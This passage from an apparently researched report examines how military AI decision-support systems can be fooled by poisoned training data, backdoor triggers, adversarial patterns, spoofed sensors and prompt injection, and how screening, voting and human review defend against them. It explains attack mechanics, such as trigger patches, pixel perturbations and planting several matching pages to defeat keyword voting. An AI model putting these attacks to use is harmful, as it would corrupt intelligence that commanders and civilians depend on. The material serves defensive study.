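| 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 25.0, 25.0 | 2 | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| 10.0, 10.1, 25.0, 25.0, 25.0 | 3 | 19.0 | 25.0 |

A single false report can shift the mean by any amount. If the single false report were 1,000 km, the mean would be 208 km, but the median, the middle value, would still be 10.2 km. The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of all reports are false, but if three out of five are false, the enemy can choose the median.

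The median is therefore reliable only if most of the independent sources are accurate. If four drones take their position from the same spoofed satellite signal and a fifth uses landmarks, the median falls among the four false positions. Similarly, in a simple vote, hundreds of AIS messages would have outvoted the webcams that showed the two warships in Odesa. Software can reduce this problem by grouping reports that share a dependency, such as a satellite signal, a supplier or an AI model, and giving each group one vote. An analyst should also check an outlier before the software discards it, because it may come from the only sensor that the enemy didn't reach.

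NSA's joint guidance advises letting several distinct AI models vote, so that if poisoned data affect only some of them, the others can outvote the affected ones. The same condition applies here, because models trained on the same poisoned dataset may all be wrong.

### What three reports are worth

Many military questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an artillery battery has moved into the northern tree line. Suppose the staff initially put the chance at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Reports of a battery are four times likelier if there is one than if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 4:

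three independent reports: 1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 88%;

three copies of one report: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31%.

The analyst sees three reports in both cases. If there is an 88% chance that the battery is there, a commander might well send a drone or ready the guns, while at 31% it is probably not there. The analyst can't tell from the content of the reports which figure is right, because that depends on where the reports came from.

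Often the truth is in between, for instance when three journalists interview the same villager but each also looks around. If errors follow a normal distribution and any two reports have correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a standard result that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use as a starting point. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5. That would put the chance of a battery at between 40% and 50%, depending on how one models the errors. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand reports are worth less than two independent ones. An enemy who floods the web with variants of one story gains very little from a system that estimates the correlation correctly, and a great deal from one that assumes it is zero.

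### How an AI-DSS counts one rumour several times

A villager posts that guns are hidden in the tree line. A local news site quotes the post, and a Telegram channel translates the article. An intelligence officer mentions the translation in a signed report, and a language model includes that report in a briefing. The next morning, another officer asks whether there is artillery in the area. The retrieval software finds the post, the article, the translation, the report and the briefing, and the language model writes that five sources agree, although the other four all derive from the post. No one lied, except possibly the villager, and the signatures on the report and the briefing are valid.

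This gets worse when two programs repeatedly exchange estimates and treat each reply as new evidence. According to *State Estimation* (2026), a text on tracking and sensor fusion, their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero even though only one observation was ever made. Suppose two headquarters have the same estimate of the howitzer's position, with an uncertainty of 100 m. If each merges the other's estimate with its own as if they were independent, both will report an uncertainty of about 71 m. After five exchanges they will report 18 m, and artillery officers may believe that they can hit the gun with fewer shells.

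Roboticists have studied this problem for years. Two estimates may share an error because they rely on the same map, or because one already contains the other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends exchanging only what each new measurement adds, where possible, instead of the merged estimate. If the dependence is unknown, software can use covariance intersection. For a single quantity such as distance, it combines two estimates A and B as follows:

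1/variance = ω × 1/(variance of A) + (1 − ω) × 1/(variance of B),

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, agreement alone never makes the result more precise than the better of the two estimates. In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), both estimates have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would give 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1. The two headquarters would still report 100 m after five exchanges. The price is that, if the estimates really were independent, the method would throw away useful information.

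Covariance intersection works on numbers and cannot combine written reports. To find out how language models weigh dependent reports, Shao and colleagues gave four of them 2,976 small puzzles. In each, two sources sent three reports apiece, every report was 65% reliable, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from one source depended on each other, so the correct answer could be calculated exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies of one report the weight of 2.9 independent ones. With that weight, the 31% in the tree-line example would become 86%. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight overall.

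Telling models to count each source only once reduced Haiku's error when the reports were copies but increased it when they were independent. The two strongest models also did worse on independent reports, because the instruction led them to disregard two-thirds of the evidence. A blanket instruction is therefore a poor substitute for information about how the reports are related. The prompts in this test included that information, but social media posts do not.

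Software can try to detect from the text which reports are copies of one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested a program that sorted news articles into chains of copies and showed a language model one article from each chain. The researchers had inserted false claims into a collection of 15,084 real articles. Without the sorting, the model phi4 accepted 57–67% of these claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the articles were plain copies, 14% when an AI had reworded them, and 34% when the AI had also invented new details. The sorting also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for another model, Llama 3.2.

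These results are encouraging, but the test for reworded copies recognised only 17% of articles that real newsrooms had derived from a shared source. The researchers also regard sources that collude without copying each other as an unsolved problem. A competent enemy staff would build the plywood gun, fake the radio call and write the villager's post separately, so software would find no shared wording. Linking each claim to its source would expose the five-document rumour, because all five documents lead back to one post, but the staged battery would appear to have three separate origins. Exposing the battery requires a source that the enemy did not anticipate, such as a thermal camera or a patrol.

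Asking another AI for a second opinion may add little. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models in more than ten million trials and found that models more readily accept a wrong answer if it resembles their own typical mistakes. Two tools built on the same model could therefore confirm each other's errors. In some of the tests, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Developers should probably let a check block an entry instead of adding its verdict to the text that the model reads.

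### The cost of alerts

Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulated records and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If it scans 10,000 records, of which 10 are manipulated, it will flag about 9 manipulated records and 100 genuine ones.

| | Manipulated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Missed or correctly passed | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |

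Nine of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the staff will spend about 18 hours finding nine manipulated records, and the tenth, which the detector missed, will still be in the knowledge base. Genuine records outnumber manipulated ones by 999 to 1, so even a well-made detector that wrongly flags a small share of genuine records can produce mostly false alerts.

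There are three ways to improve the ratio, each with a drawback:

- **Fewer false alarms.** At a rate of 0.1%, about 47% of alerts would be real. But a stricter threshold usually misses more manipulations too, as the field test in Norway showed.
- **A second check on every alert.** If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, 89% of the remaining alerts will be real, though the two checks together catch only 81% of manipulated records. If one wrong clock makes a genuine record fail both checks, the second adds nothing.
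- **A narrower search.** If 5 of the 500 records behind tomorrow's strikes are manipulated, the original detector's alerts will be right about 48% of the time. Everything outside those 500 goes unexamined.

Narrowing the search seems the best place to start, because it also puts the analysts' time where an error would do the most harm.

An adversary can exploit the limit on that time. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, modelled a security team that inspects only the files that differ most from its training data, 500 of them in most experiments. A malicious file can look abnormal and still escape inspection if it looks less strange than the 500th file on the list. In a headquarters, an enemy could help a false report escape inspection by sending many harmless but peculiar reports for analysts to check instead.

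### Drift or attack?

An alarm about unusual data does not show why the data is unusual. In war, neither half of the joint guidance's rule of thumb (gradual change suggests drift, abrupt change suggests attack) is very reliable.

In *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks*, Sharma, Owens and Kiernan (2026), of the telecoms company Ericsson, simulated slow attacks on mobile networks that take their time from satellites. A spoofer gradually shifted the clocks away from the correct time, and software looked for base stations whose clocks drifted together. The table shows the share of attacks that the software detected within five minutes.

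| Speed of the false drift (nanoseconds per second) | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 5.0 | 100% |

False alarms occurred in fewer than 1% of five-minute periods, but that is still two or three a day for each group of base stations. The slowest attacks were the hardest to detect, so a defender who dismisses gradual change as harmless drift helps an attacker who moves slowly. Sharma and colleagues instead treat a steady drift as a sign of spoofing, and a sudden step that settles down as a sign of maintenance.

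An attacker who shifts the time by 0.1 nanoseconds per second needs more than four hours to exceed the 1,500 nanoseconds of error that the network tolerates. A rubidium atomic clock drifts at about a tenth of that speed, so comparing the manipulated time with the clock's would reveal the attack well before then. To stay hidden behind the clock's own drift, the attacker would need almost 42 hours. The same approach could work for other data. A reference that the enemy can't alter doesn't stop a slow attack, but it limits how fast the attack can go undetected.

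The other half of the rule fails because war itself causes abrupt changes. Raymaker and colleagues note that the 2026 war with Iran brought commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost to a standstill. The data reaching a model trained on ordinary traffic would have changed abruptly even if every ship had reported its true position. Many did not, because the war also brought widespread interference with satellite navigation. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) had warned that an attacker might inject false data during a genuine change. The start of an offensive would be an ideal time to do this, because the enemy then has the most to hide and genuine changes are already setting off alarms.

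Software that detects drift helps only partly, because it measures whether data have changed, not why. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) pointed out that designers of most such detectors had not considered an adversary. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) then constructed changes that commonly used detectors miss. In experiments in *Online AutoML* (2026) that poisoned data from networks of connected devices, few of the drift alarms coincided with the poisoning, and there was no clear overlap when the attack swapped labels.

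Yang and colleagues found, however, that some changes that made malicious software look harmless to a classifier worked poorly against the drift detector used alongside it. It is harder for an attacker to fool two differently built programs than to fool either one alone.

The speed of a change in the data is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of attacks and 40% of innocent changes are abrupt. An abrupt change would then raise the probability of an attack from 10% to only 14%. Other evidence should better distinguish attacks from innocent changes.

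| Question | Suggests drift or a real change | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources changed? | All sensors of one type, or everything after one software update | Receivers within range of one transmitter, or data from one account or supplier |
| Does an independent reference agree? | Yes, it shows the same change | No, it contradicts the new data |
| What do the logs show? | A new data format, a repair or a change of units | An unexplained login or edit |
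| Where are the errors? | Spread over many kinds of case | Concentrated where they help the enemy |
| What does somebody see on the spot? | The world has changed | The world is as it was |

None of these answers is conclusive alone. An attacker may have tampered with the software update, and errors can help the enemy by chance. But faking all five would be much harder for an enemy than choosing a suitable speed.

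Answering the last question provides the most information but takes the most resources. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on financial fraud, explains why statistics can't replace it. When fraudsters imitate legitimate customers, the incoming data looks normal while the model's decisions get worse. Nobody finds out until the true outcomes arrive, and by then developers may have retrained the model on corrupted labels. A headquarters could shorten that delay by sending a second drone or a patrol to a few randomly chosen places every day, including places where the software reports nothing unusual.

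It could also use its own forces as a test, since it knows where they are. If the AI-DSS starts to misplace friendly trucks, or stops recognising them, enemy movements can't be the cause. This would catch spoofing and many kinds of drift, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears only on enemy vehicles.

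## Can a model be made to withstand manipulated data?

Some manipulated data will get past every check on incoming reports, and a model may contain a backdoor before it receives its first report. Developers can limit the damage by changing how they train a model and how they let it use its inputs. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Main cost | Attack it does not stop |
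|---|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Poisoned items that look unusual | A set of known clean data; some good items lost | Poison that looks ordinary |
| Training on disturbed inputs | Small changes to live inputs, such as painted patterns | Several times the computing; often some normal accuracy | Decoys, and changes unlike those used in training |
| Voting among separately trained models | A limited number of poisoned items | Many models, each trained on little data | Poison in a component that all the models share |
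| Separating instructions from data | Commands hidden in retrieved documents | Extra model runs; less use of context | False statements |

### Screening military images

The NSA's joint guidance recommends anomaly detection and filtering before every training run. But the agencies concede that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, which they call a "best-effort endeavor".

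In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested data screening for military object detectors, which are models that find and label each object in a picture. Because public military datasets are scarce, they built their own dataset from online material, with 1,456 pictures showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

They first tried to poison a detector with a published attack called BadDet. They pasted a small coloured square into some training pictures and changed the labels to "military truck", so that the detector would later mistake anything shown with the square for a truck. The table gives the attacker's best result against the YOLOv10 detector at each level of poisoning. Without poisoning, the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 94.9%.

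| Training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attack therefore needed a large share of the data, and ordinary tests would have exposed an attack strong enough to work half the time. In many cases, the poisoned detectors mislabelled pictures without the square as trucks about as frequently as pictures with it, so the wrong labels, rather than the square, may have caused much of the effect. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical in its current form. But they warn that attacks on simpler image classifiers can work with correct labels and far fewer poisoned pictures, and that the risk would be much greater if someone adapted these attacks to object detection.

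The screening method AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange patches badly. The software measures the rebuilding error in every 25-by-25-pixel window of a 320-by-320-pixel picture. It flags the picture if its largest error is unusual compared with the largest errors in a small set of clean pictures. For the military dataset, 99 clean pictures were enough, a number people can check by hand.

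The scores below give the probability that a method rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Everyday photos (MS COCO) | Everyday photos (VOC2007) | Military dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD, built to locate patches | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM, built for factory inspection | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
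| TRACE, built to detect patches | 0.924 | 0.939 | not tested |

The TRACE figures come from its own developers. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on MS COCO, probably because they are designed for sets of pictures that all show nearly the same object.

AutoDetect detects small patches poorly. On MS COCO, its score fell to 0.503 for a square of 10 by 10 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches matter, but a 10-pixel square produced the 39.4% success rate in their poisoning test. A smaller window raised the score for these squares only to 0.632 and made larger ones harder to detect. The team added every patch digitally and did not test whether removing the flagged pictures produces a safer detector.

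Developers can often accept losing some genuine training pictures to false alarms, but a screen for unusual pictures may discard the rare genuine ones that matter most for training, such as pictures of a howitzer under a new type of netting.

### A proof that effective poison can be detected

A screening method that works against known attacks may fail against new ones. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a test that does not depend on how the attacker chose the poisoned data.

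The developer trains one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data, then gives both the same picture. For each model, the software lists the labels that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate ε. If the two lists have no label in common, the test flags the picture. With two independent clean datasets in which the order of items carries no information, this should happen for at most

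1 − (1 − ε)²

of pictures, or 9.75% if ε is 5%. An effective attack always produces lists with nothing in common, because the clean model has ruled out the attacker's label and the poisoned model has ruled out everything else.

This conclusion depends heavily on the definition of "effective". If the attack only makes the model's output waver between "airliner" and "fighter jet", the guarantee does not cover it, although the attack could still delay a decision.

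The experiments show the same gap. When 0.1% of a set of small photographs was poisoned, the attack almost always succeeded, but the test missed only about 2% of pictures with the trigger and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. When 0.002% was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, and the test missed about 48% of pictures with the trigger. The test missed 9% of cases of Witches' Brew, a subtler attack that slightly changes many pictures without altering their labels.

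The proof covers models that choose from a fixed list of labels and attacks that alter existing items to plant a trigger, but not attacks that add new items. It also requires known clean data, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much it needs. The test therefore suits an armed force that once had a clean dataset and wants to know whether anyone has tampered with later versions. It is less useful for a first purchase from an unknown supplier.

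### Outnumbering the poison

If screening misses some poisoned data, the joint guidance suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" it. The agencies limit this advice to cases with few poisoned samples, and note that it works only during training. They suggest making slightly changed copies of existing items as one way to obtain the extra data.

The 250-document study contradicts the simplest version of this advice, since more than 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the backdoor. Clean data may help more if the model sees it after the poisoned data. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly it did so varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

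Adding clean data can also do harm. Clarke and colleagues trained the German-answering model on number lists, and it acquired its backdoor only after they added clean lists. They found the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits, which they poisoned with 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The network then misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

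Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so training can't separate the two without a contrast. In their simplified formula, the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)],

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is then

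- 3% without clean data;
- 3% with 100,000 unrelated clean examples (q = 0);
- 76% with 100,000 closely matching ones (q = 1).

The first and last figures are close to those measured in the German experiment.

This therefore casts doubt on the agencies' proposal to add slightly changed copies, because copies of clean pictures resemble the original task as closely as possible. But Clarke and colleagues did not test such copies, and they used small models, mostly in fine-tuning. They also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened the poison, and in their own tests extreme dilution reduced the effect again.

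Data can pass screening and still be harmful, so developers should test a dataset again after merging it with others. They could also remove features that identify a source, such as a contractor's file template or picture border, which might act as triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it as a defence. They did find, however, that the German answers disappeared in all nine settings when they removed the trigger name from their number lists.

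### Training on disturbed inputs

An enemy can paint a pattern on a truck that fools a model even if the model's training data were clean. Developers can defend against this with adversarial training, which applies the robustness formula (the smallest worst-case penalty). For each training picture, software looks for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed picture with the correct label.

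A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "howitzer", and the picture scores 1.5. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the most harmful direction lowers the total by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

so the score becomes −0.5 and the howitzer disappears. No single pixel has changed noticeably. Adversarial training pushes the model to rely less on thousands of faint clues and more on a few strong ones, such as the outline of the barrel. The faint clues also help with ordinary pictures, however, so accuracy on these often falls.

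Searching for harmful changes makes training slower. If the software needs ten steps to find each change, and each step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about eleven times as long. The finished model runs at normal speed, which matters on a drone.

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will withstand manipulation, even of the kinds used in training. The developers' search may miss the most harmful change, and an enemy with more time may find it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have recently extended adversarial training to poisoned labels. It adds that both adversarial training and data screening often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

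A model trained on faint noise may also fail against a large printed panel. For a military vehicle, developers would need to include paint, netting, mud and smoke in the training, each at several distances and angles. This would still not protect against a plywood howitzer, because the model is supposed to label anything that looks like a howitzer as one. The method also does not reliably remove a backdoor, since the search for inputs that fool the model may never find the trigger.

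### Voting among separately trained models

Voting provides the guarantee that adversarial training lacks, but only against poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data among many models so that each item reaches only one. A hash of the item determines which model receives it, so an attacker can't redirect it by changing other items. The models train separately and then vote on each new picture, so adding or removing one training item can change at most one vote.

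Suppose 100 models look at the drone picture, and 70 vote for "howitzer", 20 for "truck" and 10 for other labels. The most that an attacker can achieve with one added or removed item is to turn a howitzer vote into a truck vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 25 such changes, the vote is 45 to 45, and a rule fixed in advance breaks the tie. The number of changes that can't alter the result is

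(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the tie rule favours the winner and 1 if it favours the runner-up. That gives (70 − 20) / 2 = 25 changes, or (70 − 20 − 1) / 2 = 24.5, rounded down to 24. Altering an item counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, which may go to a different model. In either case, then, the result is safe against 12 altered items.

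The calculation holds whatever the poisoned items contain, but only up to a limit, as with the median of several sensor readings. It guarantees a stable answer but not a correct one, because the vote is just as stable if 70 models mistake a plywood gun for a howitzer.

This method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column shows how many items can be added or removed with the correct answer still guaranteed for half of the test pictures.

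| Dataset | Models | Normal accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 pictures) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small everyday photographs (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Recognising vehicles in a landscape is probably more like recognising the photographs than the digits. For the photographs, the guarantee covered at most 9 changes in 50,000 items, and few commanders would accept the model's normal accuracy.

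### Better guarantees since 2020

Researchers have since improved the guarantee. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item in several models according to a fixed plan, so the vote can tolerate more changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests a limit to such gains. If its conjecture is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Better learning from small datasets would then be the main way to improve it.

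The original calculation also makes the worst-case assumption that one changed item always changes a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many wrong labels each model can withstand. On the same small photographs, ten models then tolerated 219 changed labels for half of the correctly classified pictures, while 1,000 models tolerated 173. Developers may therefore need far fewer models than earlier work suggested. But this guarantee covers only changed labels and assumes that the pictures themselves are genuine. The calculation is also exact only for idealised networks of unlimited width and approximate for real ones.

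*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to linked records, which an AI-DSS stores in large numbers. The guarantee still applies when records depend on one another, as long as changing one record can't move another to a different model.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model, each on 100 of 50,000 examples, to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more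 hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the guarantee to 163 examples.

The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy. A force that buys a language model and adapts it would still have to trust the supplier for what the model learned before that, and training hundreds of large models from scratch would be far too expensive.

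Practical attacks may be weaker than the worst case. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model, but in less than 6% against a vote among 20 models.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting protects against backdoors if the attacker has to poison training data to make the trigger work. Ghitu and Wicker are more cautious and list triggered backdoors among the open problems, along with misleading inputs and prompt injection.

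### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection needs a different defence because the attacker doesn't change the model at all.

The least demanding measure is to mark where each passage came from. Software places every retrieved document between special markers, removes any copies of those markers from the document, and tells the model to treat the enclosed text only as evidence. Developers can also train the model to follow this rule. This adds little delay, but the model still reads everything as text, so a cleverly worded instruction in a document may still work. Ghitu and Wicker count training with special security tokens among defences that are largely heuristic, meaning they come without proof.

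A stricter design limits what the model can do after reading untrusted text. One model reads the town's web page about road closures and may only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the road, the date and the type of vehicle. Ordinary software checks the form, and a second model writes the briefing without seeing the page. An instruction on the page to leave out military traffic could still corrupt that page's form, but it could not alter other entries or send an order. However, the form has no room for unexpected details, such as a remark that the bridge looks newly reinforced.

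Having the model read documents separately can also limit the influence of each one. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 defence with a formal guarantee against corrupted documents. The language model answers the question separately for each retrieved document. Software then collects the keywords that appear in many answers, and the model uses them to write a final answer. In another version, software combines the model's next-word probabilities from the separate documents and accepts a word only if it leads by a wide margin.

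If the software retrieves ten documents and keeps only keywords that appear in at least three answers, a single planted page cannot add anything to the final answer on its own, whatever instruction or falsehood it contains. But the system needs eleven model runs instead of one. It also has difficulty with facts spread over several documents, such as when one names the brigade and another names the bridge. Worse for intelligence work, it discards a true report that only one source carries.

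An adversary can defeat the defence in this example by planting three pages that make the same false claim. In a data void, these may be the only pages on the subject. Counting pages with a common origin as one source, as with sensor reports, would make the attack harder.

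## Can commanders and staff catch what the software misses?

If a false report gets past the filters and the model, only the officer who reads the result can still catch it. That officer needs time to examine the result, information that did not come through the same software, the skill to interpret that information, and the authority to reject the result. An AI-DSS can take away any of these even when a person still formally makes the decision.

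### How a check becomes a formality

Checking the software's output takes a lot of staff time. Maven averaged 340 targets a day during Operation Epic Fury. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 57 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. Planning software can produce even more to review. In DASH 2, a US Air Force experiment, two vendors' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Spending one minute on each solution from just one program would take an officer about five hours per problem.

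Software can also remove information that reviewers need to compare options. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a system that filters out the alternatives and shows the commander a single "best" target. A commander who sees three possible artillery positions can weigh them against each other, but one who sees only the northern tree line can do little except approve or refuse it. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Training in scepticism helps people question a recommendation, but it does not show them the options that the software filtered out.

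In an exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras when a role-player in a simple disguise left by a side exit with their head lowered. The software ranked that camera's footage as unimportant. An analyst found the role-player only by rewinding the footage and looking for an uneven walk, after another sensor suggested that the person had left. This worked because the analyst had a second source and could still access the raw video.

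Staff can lose a skill if they leave most of the task to software. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports on research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the models even when they knew the answer was wrong. The article also cites a paper, co-written at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which warns that language models can make their users' reasoning more alike. That would make a colleague's agreement a weaker check. Neither piece of research measured deskilling in a headquarters, and the article found little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. A force could measure deskilling by having staff identify a small share of vehicles without the software and tracking their scores over the years.

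An officer's authority to refuse a target can exist only on paper. Talbert points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. How officers are evaluated and promoted matters at least as much, because those who expect punishment for hesitating will seldom refuse.

### Experiments with false advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias in a security setting used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of those rounds.

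With AI advice, the probability of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more dependent on it than none would. But much of the advice was correct, so the switching rate measures how much the advice influenced people, not how often they made mistakes.

In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. Their comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores. They estimated that cadets switched to a false AI answer in 8.3% of the rounds in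 which the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. The paper's headline rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, also count rounds in which the AI was right.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the public participants, and took part three years later. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system more is usually sensible, but here the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, and an adversary who poisoned a well-tested system would benefit from its reputation.

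Australian officer cadets were even less easily misled. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets video clips of a person approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels that imitated an AI's, and some of those labels were deliberately false. Neither correct nor false labels had a statistically significant effect on their decisions.

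The cadets could see the person for themselves, however, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. In one set of clips, they made many more mistakes when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably reduce those mistakes. So the cadets resisted false labels partly by ignoring all labels, including correct ones. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

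People did far worse when the picture was hard to see. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), a study by three British universities and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested people on drone surveillance in virtual reality. They worked in poor light while an AI cue on the display pointed to the right or the wrong answer. The researchers then combined individual answers into simulated teams that decided by majority vote.

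| Team size | Accuracy when the cue was correct | Accuracy when the cue was false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 46.5% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 42.6% |

Guessing would have scored 50%. Voting did not help because the false cue pushed everybody towards the same mistake, as a spoofed signal does to sensors that share it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the eight-person teams' score to just 54.4%, since even people who felt very sure were right only about 58% of the time. Teams reached 68.3% when the researchers weighted members' votes by brain signals recorded before each answer, but using electrodes would be impractical in a headquarters.

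Written intelligence may be even harder to check. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* cites a test in which expert reviewers accepted fake reports on cyber threats as often as real ones. The test had only ten reviewers, but the survey found no other directly relevant evidence. It calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in this field.

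*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the largest recent military experiment. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI-DSS, especially if many civilians might die. The team found no automation bias. However, a general reluctance to follow AI doesn't show that participants could pick out its false recommendations, and neither account reports testing whether they could.

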